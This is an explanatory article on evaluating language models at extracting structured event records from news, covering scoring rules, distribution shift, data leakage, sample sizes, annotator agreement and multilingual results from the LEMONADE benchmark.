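# Does the accuracy of language models at extracting facts from news carry over to other languages, outlets and years?

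## Extraction, how it is scored, and what can change between test and use

Event extraction turns news reports into structured records of who did what to whom, where and when, and how many people died. Conflict monitors, health agencies, social scientists and financial firms use these records to follow events across far more articles than their staff could read. Older software matched each article against dictionaries of verbs and actor names. *When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough* (He, Brandt and colleagues, 2026) notes that this approach can break when the wording or the coding scheme changes. Large language models fill in the record without a dictionary, using a plain-language description of its fields.

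Developers usually measure a model's accuracy at extracting facts on news articles in one language, from a few outlets and a few past years. Users then assume the figure holds for the articles they care about. Whether it does depends on how the two sets of articles differ, and partly on how the developers score the model's answers.

### From article to record

Take an invented report, published on Wednesday 5 March 2025:

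> Gunmen on motorcycles attacked a market in Dorvale on Tuesday, killing seven traders, police said. The Kesh Liberation Front denied involvement. Twelve soldiers died in a clash with the group last month.

A human coder fills in the record by following a codebook, the written rules that define each label. Researchers then score a model's output against the coder's answers, called the gold labels. The model output in this table is also invented.

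| Field | Gold label | Model output | Exact match? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event type | Attack on civilians | Attack on civilians | Yes |
| Place | Dorvale | Dorvale | Yes |
| Date | 4 March 2025 | (blank) | No |
| Attacker | Unidentified gunmen | Kesh Liberation Front | No |
| Target | Traders | Market traders | No |
| Deaths | 7 | 7 | Yes |

Precision is the share of the model's answers that are right. The model gave five answers and three match, so precision is 0.60. Recall is the share of the gold labels that the model found, here three of six, or 0.50. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

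$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.60 \times 0.50}{0.60 + 0.50} \approx 0.55$$

The blank date lowers only recall. The wrong attacker lowers both, because the model gave a false answer and also missed the true one.

"Market traders" fails under exact match because it isn't the same string as the gold label, though few readers would call the answer wrong. Overlap scoring gives partial credit for shared words. Half of the model's words appear in the gold label and all of the gold label's words appear in the output, so that field gets an F1 of 0.67. If the scorer accepts the answer as correct, four fields are right and F1 for the record rises from 0.55 to 0.73, with no change in the model. A stricter convention requires every field in the record to match, which gives this output a score of zero.

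Micro-F1 pools the answers from all articles before computing the score, so common event types dominate it. Macro-F1 computes a score for each event type and averages these scores, so a rare type counts as much as a common one.

De Longueville (2025), in *Natural Language Processing vs Large Language Models*, describes language models as prodigious extractors that work without task-specific training, but argues that researchers must still measure their precision and recall against texts labelled by people.

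### What a wrong record costs

F1 counts every wrong answer equally, but some errors do much more harm than others to the people who use the records. *Measurement of event data from text* (2025) argues that precision matters more than overall accuracy in event data because a false record can do so much damage. It gives the example of a record that a world leader was assassinated when no assassination took place.

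A wrong date on a single news story can move a company's share price. In September 2008 Google's crawler found a story about United Airlines' 2002 bankruptcy on a Florida newspaper's website. The article had no dateline and the only date on the page was the current one, so Google News indexed the story as new, according to Cohen's *Update on United Airlines story* (2008). United's shares, which had closed at $12.30 the previous Friday, fell as low as $3, according to the Los Angeles Times' *United's shares plunge 76% on bogus bankruptcy report* (2008). They ended the day down 11.2%, and *The persistent effects of a false news shock*, a later study of the episode, found the price still abnormally low after three trading sessions. A language model can make the same error by filling a date field from the wrong part of a page, although none was involved in this case.

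Conflict data have suffered from duplicates and false locations. In 2014 the news site FiveThirtyEight counted kidnappings in Nigeria using GDELT, an automated catalogue of events in the world's news. GDELT listed 151 kidnappings for the day the Chibok schoolgirls were abducted, but OpenNews' *GDELT and the Problem of Decontextualized Data* pointed out that these were 151 reports of one crime. GDELT also placed kidnappings with no stated location at the centre of the country, so FiveThirtyEight's map showed a cluster there. Salon's *FiveThirtyEight issues brutally honest correction* (2014) reprinted the site's admission of the error. ACLED (Armed Conflict Location and Event Data), a database of political violence and protest, still relies on human researchers, who code more than 375,000 events a year from sources in over 100 languages. Its users include the United Nations, the World Bank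 and insurers. Muki and Owolabi warn in *Are LLMs Ready for Conflict Monitoring?* (2026) that if a model took over that work and tended to shift blame from soldiers to rebels, the error could distort decisions about aid and the protection of civilians.

In disease surveillance, a missing record is more often the serious mistake. The World Health Organization's EIOS system (Epidemic Intelligence from Open Sources) processes hundreds of thousands of articles a day, according to WHO's *Collaboration* page. South Korea's disease agency used it to screen nearly 100,000 articles between June and October 2023 and detected 425 events. According to the EIOS Newsletter, eight of them were detected an average of 20 days before the official notice, so missing one of those eight would have meant losing almost three weeks of warning on average. Language models look useful for this task. Tanev, Stefanovitch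 and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Performance of Large Language Models for Event Detection and Extraction*, tested open models on 800 health-news abstracts. The best reached an F1 of 0.84 for the number of human deaths, against 0.64 for a rule-based system. However, the abstracts contained only titles and lead sentences, and a full article has more numbers that a model could confuse.

In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) had 18 models redo 37 labelling tasks from published social science studies, then used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses. Even the strongest models led to the wrong conclusion for about 31% of hypotheses, and small models for about half. A model's measured performance on the task accounted for only 8% of the explained variation in this risk. How close a result was to the threshold of statistical significance mattered much more.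 A good F1 score therefore gives little assurance that a study relying on a small effect will reach the right conclusion.

### Instructions, examples or further training

To extract records with a language model, a user supplies the article, a short instruction and a schema that lists and describes the fields. *What Quality Engineers Need to Know About Generative AI* (Megahed, Chen and colleagues, 2026) warns that the model can return every field in the correct format and still get the contents wrong, for instance by supplying a plausible cause that the document never mentions.

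A model used zero-shot is given only instructions. It then relies on the ordinary meanings of the label names, which may be broader than the codebook's definitions. He and colleagues measured the effect with 15 event types and four open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters (small by current standards). Mean macro-F1 was 0.457 when the prompt contained only the label names and 0.633 when it also contained definitions, examples and rules for hard cases. But reversing the order of the codebook's entries changed 21.2% of the answers, even though the definitions stayed the same. So a zero-shot system can make errors on new material where its ordinary sense of a label differs from the codebook's, and its errors may also depend on incidental details of the prompt, such as the order of entries.

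Few-shot prompting adds worked examples to the prompt. These can show the model where one label ends and the next begins, or how long an extracted place name should be. But five examples from English wire reports don't show how a Portuguese regional paper describes a land dispute, and the model may copy a habit from them that suits only English wire reports.

A fine-tuned model has had further training on labelled examples, often many thousands. This tends to produce the best scores on similar text. Two models that Muki and Owolabi fine-tuned on ACLED records reached accuracies of 0.94 to 0.97 on records from the same database, compared with 0.62 to 0.79 for four small models that were only prompted. Fine-tuning can also teach a model shortcuts, such as relying on a stock phrase that one news agency uses for one type of attack, which stop working when the text comes from a different agency.

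### Three ways the material can change

A distribution shift is any difference between the test and actual use in the articles (*x*) and their correct labels (*y*). *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) defines each of the three standard forms by the probability that changes and the one that stays fixed.

**The inputs change.** In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, *p(x)*, changes, but *p(y | x)*, the chance that a given article has a given label, stays the same. A French-language local paper covers the Dorvale attack, calls the gunmen by a village nickname and leaves the death toll to the last paragraph. The correct record is the same as before, but the model has to extract it from different wording.

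**The label mix changes.** In label shift, also called prior probability shift, the share of each event type, *p(y)*, changes, while the way articles about each type read, *p(x | y)*, stays the same. Suppose a model finds 90% of the articles about attacks and wrongly flags 5% of all others. On a test set with 1,000 articles about attacks and 1,000 about other things, it produces 900 correct flags and 50 false ones, for a precision of 0.95 and an F1 of 0.92. In a country where only 100 of 2,000 articles are about attacks, the same detection and false-flag rates produce 90 correct flags and 95 false ones, so precision falls to 0.49 and F1 to 0.63.

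**The meaning of a label changes.** In concept shift, the article stays the same but the right answer changes, so *p(y | x)* changes. In the codebook that He and colleagues used, an activist's announcement of a hunger strike against the security forces counts as a threat, holding the strike counts as a protest, and ending it after negotiations counts as yielding. Another project might label all three articles "protest". The right label for an actor can also change over time. For example, "state leader" was once correct for the last Shah of Iran but later was not.

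Changes in what labels mean are the hardest to handle. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) notes that no learning system can be robust to arbitrary changes in how inputs relate to labels, because nothing in its training data reveals them. With a language model, the user can in principle get around this by putting the new codebook in the prompt. He and colleagues tested an extreme version by reassigning the label names to different definitions. Performance was low, which suggests that the models did not simply follow the definitions in the prompt. However, the evidence is less clear because some of the original names remained elsewhere in the prompt.

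*State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022), a review of language-processing studies, uses "label shift" for a change in what the labels mean, while many statisticians use it for a change in how often each label occurs. In practice, several kinds of shift tend to happen together. For example, moving a system built on English news to Spanish-language reports from Colombia changes the language, the context and the classes of event.

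### The transfer gap

The transfer gap is the score on the original test material minus the score on the new material, for the same system and scoring rule. A positive gap means accuracy was lower on the new material.

*Closed-domain event extraction for hard news event monitoring* fine-tuned several small pretrained models on DocEE, a clean English dataset of news and Wikipedia articles. It tested them on held-out DocEE articles, then on a new set scraped from 577 English-language outlets, with stray advertisements and links left in. The table gives F1 on a scale of 0 to 100 for two of the models, RoBERTa and DeBERTa.

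| What the score measures | Original set | New set | Transfer gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event type, RoBERTa (Large) | 94.7 | 90.4 | 4.3 |
| Event type, DeBERTa (Base) | 91.7 | 93.2 | −1.5 |
| Other fields, DeBERTa (Base), exact match | 50.6 | 31.7 | 18.9 |
| Other fields, DeBERTa (Base), word overlap | 63.1 | 45.4 | 17.7 |
| The same, with credit for correct blanks | 79.2 | 71.3 | 7.9 |

Moving to the new set lowered accuracy far less on the event type than on the details. One model improved on event types, and the best model on the original set was no longer the best on the new one. The last two rows come from the same model's answers, scored in two ways. Many articles never mention some of the fields, and giving credit for leaving those fields blank shrinks the measured gap by more than half.

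These figures don't establish a cause. The new articles may have been harder, though they may have been easier to classify by event type, because the researchers kept only articles whose type two coders agreed on, which removes many ambiguous cases.

### What a model has already learned

A language model also brings prior knowledge to an article, meaning what it learned in pretraining about events, people, places and the meaning of labels. Its training cutoff is the date after which its pretraining data contain little or no text, and that date is often blurry. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) estimated cutoffs by asking models 1,713 questions about past news and looking for when the answers got worse. For xAI's Grok 4, it found a drop in answer quality in late 2024, in line with the company's declared cutoff of November 2024, though the model's own answer was November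 2023. Claude Sonnet 4 showed two drops, in February 2023 and December 2024. The release date is a safer limit on a model's prior knowledge. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) treats it as a strict upper bound as long as nobody gives the model later information, for example through its system prompt.

Contamination is the presence of test articles or their labels in a model's training data. Researchers have no agreed definition (*A Survey on Data Contamination for Large Language Models*, 2025), and some use a broader one. In *DCR*, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2025) compare the model to a student before an exam, who may have the questions and answers, only the questions, the same questions in other words, or just a tip about which chapter to study.

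With news, it is important to distinguish memorising an article from memorising an event. A model has memorised a test article if it can draw on that text, or on its gold labels, from training, and it has memorised an event if it learned the facts from any source. Pęzik and colleagues, for example, asked models who had been shot dead outside a New York hotel on 4 December 2024, without attaching an article. On average, ten outlets had carried each story behind their questions. If one outlet's report were deleted from the training data and used as the test article, a model could still learn the victim's name from the others. It could then fill in the name from memory and score higher without reading any better, even though a search of the training data would find no copies of the test article.

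## Building a test set that can reveal a failure to transfer

Consider an invented case. A monitoring group uses a language model to record political violence. It checked the system on English articles that two national papers published between 2015 and 2019, and the model named the right event type in 90% of them. In 2026 the group wants to run the same system on Spanish-language regional papers. The language, the kind of outlet and the year all change together, and the 90% figure gives no hint of whether accuracy will survive any of these changes. (All later figures for this group are invented too.)

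### Describing the articles the system will meet

The group should first collect a few weeks of articles exactly as the system will receive them, including any sports reports and broken web text that get past the filters. It can then count how many articles come from each newspaper, how many are wire copy (stories supplied by a news agency), how often each event type occurs and how many articles contain no event. The sample it labels should match these proportions.

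A test set containing only complete reports would miss the errors models make when details are missing. Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Are Effective Human Annotation Assistants*, ran eight models on terrorism reports that experts had already coded. Where the experts had marked a detail as not available, the models did the same only 3% to 39% of the time and otherwise made up an answer.

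An unrepresentative test set can also make a system look better than it is. ACE 2005, a standard collection for event detection, has 599 documents. Its usual test set is 40 newswire documents, although the collection also includes harder, informal writing. *Event Detection with Neural Networks* (2018) redrew the test set at random ten times. Almost every model's score fell, and the standard deviation of one model's scores rose from 0.86 to 2.60 points.

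### A grid of language, outlet and year

Two languages, two kinds of outlet and two periods make a grid of eight cells. The group already has labels for one of them. These are the five that matter most:

| Cell | What differs from the original |
|---|---|
| English, national, 2015–2019 | Nothing (the original test) |
| Spanish, regional, 2026 | Language, outlet and year (actual use) |
| Spanish, national, 2015–2019 | Language |
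| English, regional, 2015–2019 | Outlet |
| English, national, 2026 | Year |

The group should label the Spanish regional articles of 2026 first, because accuracy on them gives the transfer gap it cares about. Suppose that accuracy is 0.78, a gap of 12 points. That gap shows that the system needs work, but not whether the group should add Spanish examples to the prompt, add examples from regional papers or update its list of armed groups.

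Changing one factor at a time requires three more cells. If accuracy is 0.89 on the Spanish national papers and 0.81 on the English regional ones, the group should spend its money on examples of regional reporting. It could not have learned this from a single set of "new data".

These cells can still miss problems that arise only when two or more factors change together. For example, a local nickname for an armed group might appear only in Spanish regional papers. If the three separate drops add up to much less than the full gap, it is worth labelling the remaining three cells, in which two factors change at once.

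Some cells are hard to fill. For example, the region may have no English-language local papers, and using papers from another country would change the events as well as the outlet. Because the label mix affects F1, the group should sample or weight the articles so that each single-change cell has the same label mix as the original. The model version, prompt and scoring rule must stay the same throughout.

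### Why a random split hides the shift

Developers often shuffle all their articles, train on 80% of them and test on the rest. With news, this puts near-copies of the same text in both the training and test sets. Cage, Herve and Viaud (2019), in *The Production of Information in an Online World*, studied everything French news media published online in 2013 and found that only 33% of the content was original. A quarter of stories reappeared on another site in under four minutes.

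Kim (2026), in *Naver-News-KO*, measured the overlap between the training and test sets in a random split of 27,400 Korean news articles. The articles came from ten days in 2022, and many were agency stories. Of the test articles, 16.8% had a near-identical headline in the training set, and 11.9% shared their first 200 characters with a training article. Kim advises users to treat scores on this test set as optimistic, and to split the articles again if they need to test on unseen outlets or dates.

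Separately written reports of the same event cause a similar problem. Gu and colleagues show a file of eight articles about an ambush that killed three people in the Philippines in February 2022. If one of these articles is in the test set of a random 80/20 split, the chance that none of the other seven is in the training set is 0.2⁷, or about one in 78,000. Even for an event with three articles, 96% of test articles would have another report of the event in the training set. A fine-tuned model can then learn the death toll from one report and get credit for extracting it from another.

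The same thing can happen without fine-tuning if the developer takes few-shot examples from the test events or keeps adjusting the prompt until it works on the test articles.

Removing the copies may not be enough, because the training and test articles still share outlets, topics and house style. Verma (2026), in *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, examined a popular collection of real and fake news in which 19.4% of a random test set also appeared word for word in the training set. Removing the duplicates and two other giveaways (a subject label and the name of the news agency) lowered a simple classifier's F1 only from 0.994 to 0.981. Training it on some topics and testing it on others lowered F1 much more, from 0.991 to 0.807. Much of that fall came from a different mix of real and fake articles, and correcting for this raised F1 to 0.943. A fine-tuned neural model's F1 fell further, from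 0.9995 on familiar topics to 0.689 on new ones after the same correction.

Leakage also widens the measured transfer gap, because it raises the score on the original material but not on the new material. Part of the gap is then an error in the original score. If the monitoring group had fine-tuned its model on a random 80% of the 2015–2019 articles, its original score of 90% might have been too high.

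### Holding out whole events, outlets and periods

Researchers can keep related articles from appearing in both the training and test sets by grouping them before the split and assigning each group to only one set. *Southern Newswires* (2025), a study of mid-century American newspapers, gives every local version of an agency story the same group number and keeps all the versions. This is better than deleting copies because researchers can still check whether a model's output changes after a local editor has cut the story.

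Searching for shared word sequences can miss copies of a story. In *Noise-Robust De-Duplication at Scale*, Silcock, D'Amico-Wong and colleagues (2022) had people identify reprinted stories in American newspapers from 1930, 1955 and 1974. In 19% of the matching pairs, the two versions had no run of ten words in common. Grouping by shared word sequences scored 75.0 on a scale where 100 is a perfect match with the human grouping, while a neural network that compares whole articles scored 91.5. Scanning errors caused many of the mismatches, so word matching should work better on text from the web, but agencies and papers still shorten stories, which can also make copies harder to match.

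After splitting the data, a developer should check for test documents that still overlap with the training set. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which describes a collection of old Polish texts, measures the share of each test document's five-word sequences that also occur anywhere in the training set. This catches a short text copied from a longer one, such as an abridged agency story. The first check found 51 of 2,944 test documents with at least 90% of their sequences in the training set. The developers moved every document with 50% or more back to the training set and repeated the check until none remained.

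Neither method reliably groups independent reports of one event, and shared word sequences can't connect an English report with a Spanish one. Matching reports across languages requires the event's date, place and actors. Software can suggest matches, but people should check them. The most precise method that Gu and colleagues tested was right about 89% of the articles it grouped together, but it found only 51% of those that belonged together. *Counting Protests in News Articles* (2021) made checking easier by placing similar articles next to each other before people reviewed them.

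Holding out an outlet means keeping all of its articles out of training. In *Hidden Biases in Unreliable News Detection Datasets* (2021), a model that labels news as reliable or unreliable had an accuracy of 96.9% with a random split and 80.4% when the test set contained only sites absent from training. The researchers also gave sites arbitrary labels, and the models could still predict them by recognising the site. The drop in accuracy would probably be smaller for extraction, because articles from the same site usually had the same reliability label, whereas the death toll changes with every attack.

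The two splits may also differ in difficulty. *We Can Detect Your Bias* (2020) avoids this by keeping the test set fixed, at 1,200 articles from 12 outlets. It trains one version of the model with other articles from those outlets and another version without any from them, so a difference in score can't come from harder test articles. *Reliable News or Propagandist News?* (2026) tests the same classifier under several kinds of split, including random, by source and by political leaning.

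The same design works for time. *No Time Like the Present* (2022), a study of comment moderation, compares a model trained on an earlier period with one trained on a random sample from all periods, using the same amount of training data and the same test comments for both. But splitting by date can still leave the same event in both the training and test sets. For example, a regional paper in 2026 may mark the anniversary of a 2017 massacre that is also in the training set. Only grouping articles by event would detect this overlap.

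### How many articles each cell needs

Suppose the monitoring group wants to be able to detect a fall in accuracy from 0.90 to 0.85. It accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of noticing a real fall of this size. With different, independent articles in the two cells, each cell needs

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \,(0.90 \times 0.10 + 0.85 \times 0.15)}{(0.90 - 0.85)^2} \approx 680$$

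The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. The second bracket measures how much individual results vary. The formula divides by the square of the fall, so detecting a small fall takes many more articles. With 200 articles per cell, the group could reliably detect only a fall of at least about ten points, to 0.80 or lower.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives a more general version of this formula that also covers two models answering the same questions. Paired comparisons like this usually need fewer items, because the same items tend to be hard for both models. Translating the English articles into Spanish would allow a paired test of language, but translated articles from a national paper aren't written like those in a Spanish one.

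The figure of 680 assumes that each article is an independent test, which is rarely true of news. If a model mistakes a clash for an attack on civilians in one report, it is more likely to do so in other reports of the same event. Survey statisticians measure the cost with the design effect, which *GYROval* (2026) applies to language models:

$$\text{design effect} = 1 + \rho(m - 1)$$

Here *m* is the average number of articles per event and *ρ* is the correlation between results for articles about the same event. With five articles per event and a correlation of 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 0.3 × 4 = 2.2, so each cell needs about 1,500 articles.

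| Articles per event | Design effect | Articles needed per cell | Events needed per cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 680 | 680 |
| 2 | 1.3 | 890 | 440 |
| 5 | 2.2 | 1,500 | 300 |

Labelling one article per event therefore takes the least work, if the region has enough events. But it changes what the score means, because a massacre with forty reports then counts the same as a scuffle with one. This weighting suits a database with one record per event, but not a group that wants to know its error rate per article.

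The correlation of 0.3 is an assumption, so the group should estimate it from a pilot sample. On one reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was 3.05 times the naive one, which implies a design effect of about 9. On another, it was only 1.10 times the naive one. The same issue arises with the fields of a record, because six fields from one article are not independent tests.

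Outlets, like events, are clusters, and statistical corrections for clustering become unreliable with fewer than about 50 clusters, according to *GYROval*. With 11 to 20 clusters, a test that should have a 5% false alarm rate has a rate of 8% to 12%. Three hundred events are plenty, but two national papers are far too few to represent national papers in general. For a fixed number of articles, the group would learn more from thirty regional papers than from three.

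### Resampling whole events

The formula works for accuracy, which is a simple average over articles. F1 is not, so researchers usually estimate its uncertainty with a bootstrap, which imitates drawing a new test set many times. For clustered news, the procedure is:

1. Draw events at random from the cell, putting each one back after drawing it, until the number drawn equals the number of events in the cell. With four events A, B, C and D, one draw might be B, B, D, A.
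2. Take every article about each drawn event, twice if the event came up twice, and compute F1.
3. Repeat this a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the scores is the confidence interval.

To get an interval for the transfer gap, the group repeatedly resamples events from both cells and subtracts one F1 from the other each time. If an event appears in both cells, the group should draw it in both together. Resampling individual articles would count five reports of one ambush as five separate pieces of evidence and make the interval too narrow. If every event has only one article, resampling whole articles is enough.

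*evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, includes this kind of bootstrap, a sample-size calculator and corrections for multiple comparisons. The monitoring group compares four new cells with the original. Without a correction, testing each at the 5% level could bring the chance of at least one false alarm close to 20%.

### Gold labels that mean the same in every cell

The labels need to follow the same codebook in every language. *Codebook LLMs* (Halterman and Keith, 2024) points out that the Crowd Counting Consortium, which records protests in the United States, counts rallies in support of a person or policy as protests, while CAMEO, a widely used coding scheme, excludes them. If the English labels followed one of these and the Spanish labels the other, the model would seem to lose accuracy in Spanish even if it read both languages perfectly. Halterman and Keith recommend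 giving each label a short definition, notes on what else to include and what to leave out, and examples of both.

Annotators should also know the region. A Colombian paper may report a *paro armado*, literally an "armed strike", in which an armed group orders people to stay indoors and shops to close. An annotator who knows only standard Spanish might label it a labour dispute.

Labelling translations instead of the original articles adds another source of error. In *Towards Spatially Grounded and Multilingual Event Relation Extraction* (Bongard, Hu and colleagues, 2026), one annotator labelled English translations of 18 Ukrainian, Chinese and German articles. A model then extracted events from the originals, and software had to match its answers with the English labels. This matching was the main source of error, with an F1 of only 0.55 for events and 0.68 for place names. The monitoring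 group can avoid most of this error by labelling Spanish articles in Spanish and using the same category codes in both languages.

A gold label should also reflect what the article says, even if later reports corrected it. Gu and colleagues describe a case in which an early report said five people were injured and a later one said at least eight. A database with one record per event would probably store the later figure. Using that record as the gold label for both articles would penalise the model for reading the first one correctly, and would make outlets that publish early seem harder for the model to read.

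Finally, annotators should work without seeing the model's answers. The experts in the study by Gu and colleagues accepted the model's suggested country 92% of the time, and they agreed with each other more when they could see suggestions. Showing suggestions saves time in routine coding, but in a test set it biases the gold labels towards the model's answers. Training annotators also takes time. New staff on the database that Gu and colleagues studied have about eight hours of presentations, then 25 to 40 hours of supervised practice.

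### Human disagreement limits what a score can mean

Even trained annotators disagree, so a perfect model would not score 100% against one person's labels. *TripScore* (2025), a travel-planning benchmark, estimates the limit with a simple model. Suppose each annotator gives the true label with probability *r*, and spreads any errors evenly over the other *K* − 1 labels. Two annotators agree if both are right or both make the same mistake:

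$$A = r^2 + \frac{(1-r)^2}{K-1}$$

That study used three labels, and pairs of annotators agreed 72% of the time, which gives *r* ≈ 0.84. A perfect model would therefore match a single annotator only about 84% of the time.

This matters for transfer because the limit can differ between cells. Suppose the monitoring group uses three event types, and its annotators agree on 85% of the English articles and 72% of the Spanish ones. A perfect model would then score 0.92 in English and 0.84 in Spanish, which would look like a transfer gap of eight points even though the model is equally accurate in both languages. *Multilingual Twitter Sentiment Classification* found that classifiers were close to human agreement in Polish and Slovenian but below it in English. It couldn't make the comparison for five other languages because only one person had labelled the tweets.

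A model can score higher than the agreement between two annotators, although researchers often treat that agreement as the ceiling. Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, simulated two inconsistent annotators who reached an F1 of 0.58 with each other. A model trained on their labels averaged 0.67 against them, because it learned the pattern behind their answers without copying their random errors. Low agreement still predicted low scores. The formula above also puts the limit higher than the agreement rate, at 84% when annotators agree 72% of the time. But it assumes that annotators make mistakes independently, and in practice they tend to make them on the same articles.

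*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (Nakamura, Tan and Yean, 2026) is the most direct recent comparison of models and people. It uses 14 yes-or-no labelling tasks from published political science studies, with 100 texts per task. Thirteen models and the three researchers, all PhD students, applied the same codebooks. The main measure was Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. On the seven tasks where people agreed more with each other, their average alpha was 0.61, and all but the oldest model scored between 0.47 and 0.64 against them. On the other seven, people averaged 0.28 and the same models scored between 0.29 and 0.44 against them.

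Models and people also had trouble with the same texts. On the tasks with higher agreement, the models matched a person's label about 89% of the time when the other two people agreed with each other, and 66% when they didn't. A clearer codebook for one task raised agreement among the three people from 0.27 to 0.64. Several recent models improved to between 0.54 and 0.64, but two small ones got worse with the longer instructions.

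These results suggest that some apparent model errors come from an unclear codebook or an ambiguous article. They don't show that models match expert coders at extraction. The three students had no training on the tasks and did not discuss difficult cases, so a trained team would probably have agreed more. Choosing yes or no is also easier than finding the right village or death toll in a long article.

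The monitoring group should therefore have two people independently label at least some of the articles in every cell, and report their agreement next to the model's score. It should report raw agreement as well as alpha, because alpha can be low when a label is rare. In four of the 14 tasks, people agreed on more than 85% of texts but alpha was below 0.45.

Nakamura and colleagues also suggest running several models and having people review the texts on which the models disagree, as a low-effort way to find gaps in the codebook. The group can do this on a separate pilot set. The articles it uses for the final score should still be a random sample, since a test set full of texts that models disagree on would make the model look worse than it is.

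## Testing across languages

The monitoring group wants to know whether a system that works on English articles will also work on Spanish ones. The broadest test of this kind is *LEMONADE* (Semnani, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which uses ACLED's own records of 39,786 events from 171 countries. Each event is paired with a news article in one of 20 languages, including Burmese, Somali and Nepali, which no earlier event extraction dataset covered.

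ACLED's coders know the region, read the language and all follow the same codebook. When ACLED's quality team rechecked 1,265 random events, it found only five with the wrong event type. Differences between languages in LEMONADE are therefore unlikely to come from coders applying different definitions.

### From ACLED records to a test set

Semnani and colleagues started with 344,116 events from January 2024 to January 2025. They dropped social media posts, kept one article per event and removed details that the article didn't mention, because ACLED's coders often combine several sources. They also relabelled each location as the most specific place that the text supports. GPT-4o did much of this cleaning, and spot checks found 97% of the new locations accurate. GPT-4o is also one of the models tested, so its scores may be a little higher because it helped make the gold labels.

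The test has three subtasks:

- **Event detection:** choose one of 25 event types for the article.
- **Argument extraction:** fill in the fields that don't name a participant, such as the place, the number of deaths and whether the attackers targeted women.
- **Entity linking:** pick the participants from a database of 10,707 entries, which range from "Students" to Liwa' Al Hashemiyoun, a Syrian militia active since 2023.

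For the second and third subtasks, the model receives the correct event type. In the end-to-end test, it uses the event type it predicted, and if that is wrong, every other field counts as wrong too.

The training articles cover events from January to March 2024 and the test articles cover later months, so the scores of fine-tuned models also reflect any effect of time. Most languages have 500 test articles, and Japanese has the fewest, with 272.

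### Event types in 20 languages

The table gives F1 for event detection, on a scale of 0 to 100, for three models that Semnani and colleagues used zero-shot.

| Model | All languages | Best language | Worst language | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 79.6 | Dutch, 90.1 | Burmese, 71.4 | 18.7 |
| GPT-4o mini | 69.8 | Dutch, 86.6 | Chinese, 46.4 | 40.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59.5 | Italian, 85.2 | Somali, 24.0 | 61.2 |

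Weaker models score lower, and their scores vary much more between languages. But a higher score in one language doesn't mean that a model reads that language better. GPT-4o scores 72.2 in English, lower than in every other language except Burmese. It scores 86.0 in Japanese, though it probably doesn't read Japanese better than English.

The likely explanation is the label mix. Almost all the Korean and Japanese articles are about peaceful protests, while the English ones cover many kinds of event, some of them easy to confuse. Semnani and colleagues measure this variety with the effective number of event types:

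$$D = \exp\left(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\right)$$

Here *pᵢ* is the share of articles with event type *i*. *D* ranges from 1, when every article has the same type, to 25, when all 25 types are equally common. In the test articles it is 14.0 for Arabic, 10.8 for English and 1.2 for Korean. These figures would be even more uneven if the researchers hadn't reduced the number of articles of the most common types in each language.

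### What a majority-class baseline changes

A majority-class baseline, which assigns every article the most common event type in its language, scores 98.8 in Korean and 31.0 in English.

One way to take the baseline into account is to ask what share of its errors the model removes. If *B* is the baseline's score, then

$$\text{skill} = \frac{F_1 - B}{100 - B}$$

In English, the baseline is right on 31.0% of articles and GPT-4o on 72.2%, so GPT-4o's skill is (72.2 − 31.0) / (100 − 31.0) ≈ 0.60. The next table applies this formula to the scores that Semnani and colleagues report for GPT-4o. Ranks are out of all 20 languages.

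| Language | Effective event types | Baseline | GPT-4o | Rank by score | Skill | Rank by skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch | 2.0 | 82.4 | 90.1 | 1 | 0.44 | 13 |
| Italian | 1.6 | 91.6 | 89.0 | 2 | −0.31 | 16 |
| Korean | 1.2 | 98.8 | 85.6 | 5 | −11.0 | 20 |
| Somali | 6.8 | 49.4 | 80.4 | 9 | 0.61 | 6 |
| Russian | 8.8 | 23.2 | 76.6 | 12 | 0.70 | 1 |
| Spanish | 8.2 | 33.0 | 76.0 | 14 | 0.64 | 4 |
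| Arabic | 14.0 | 15.8 | 73.8 | 17 | 0.69 | 2 |
| English | 10.8 | 31.0 | 72.2 | 19 | 0.60 | 8 |
| Burmese | 11.5 | 19.0 | 71.4 | 20 | 0.65 | 3 |

Burmese moves from last place to third, and Dutch from first to thirteenth. GPT-4o does worse than the baseline in five languages: Italian, Indonesian, Korean, Chinese and Japanese.

GPT-4o can have a negative skill even if it can read Korean, because the baseline uses information that a zero-shot model doesn't have, namely which event type is most common in the test set. The figure of −11.0 is also very unstable, because the baseline gets only six of the 500 Korean articles wrong. One more correct answer from GPT-4o would raise its skill by 0.17 in Korean, compared with 0.003 in English.

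The Korean articles can still be used to measure how often the model mistakes a peaceful protest for another kind of unrest. GPT-4o mislabelled 72 of the articles, and at least 66 of those were about peaceful protests, the most common type. If a group used GPT-4o's labels to count other kinds of unrest in South Korea, most of its records would be false.

GPT-4o mini's poor result in Chinese could likewise come mostly from one repeated mistake with a single label. It got 268 of 500 articles wrong, and at least 215 of those were of the most common type. Without Chinese, the difference between its best and worst languages would be 35.0 points instead of 40.2.

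Skill scores are only a rough correction, because some event types are harder to tell apart than others, no matter how common they are. A later section covers a better correction, which reweights the articles to a common label mix. Small differences in the table may also be due to chance. With 500 articles, a score of about 75 has a margin of error of nearly four points.

The English and Spanish baselines are close (31.0 and 33.0), which makes this one of the easier comparisons for the monitoring group to interpret. GPT-4o scores 3.8 points higher in Spanish, which could easily be chance, and Llama 3.1 8B scores 55.0 in both languages. Neither result suggests that the group should expect much lower scores from a change of language alone.

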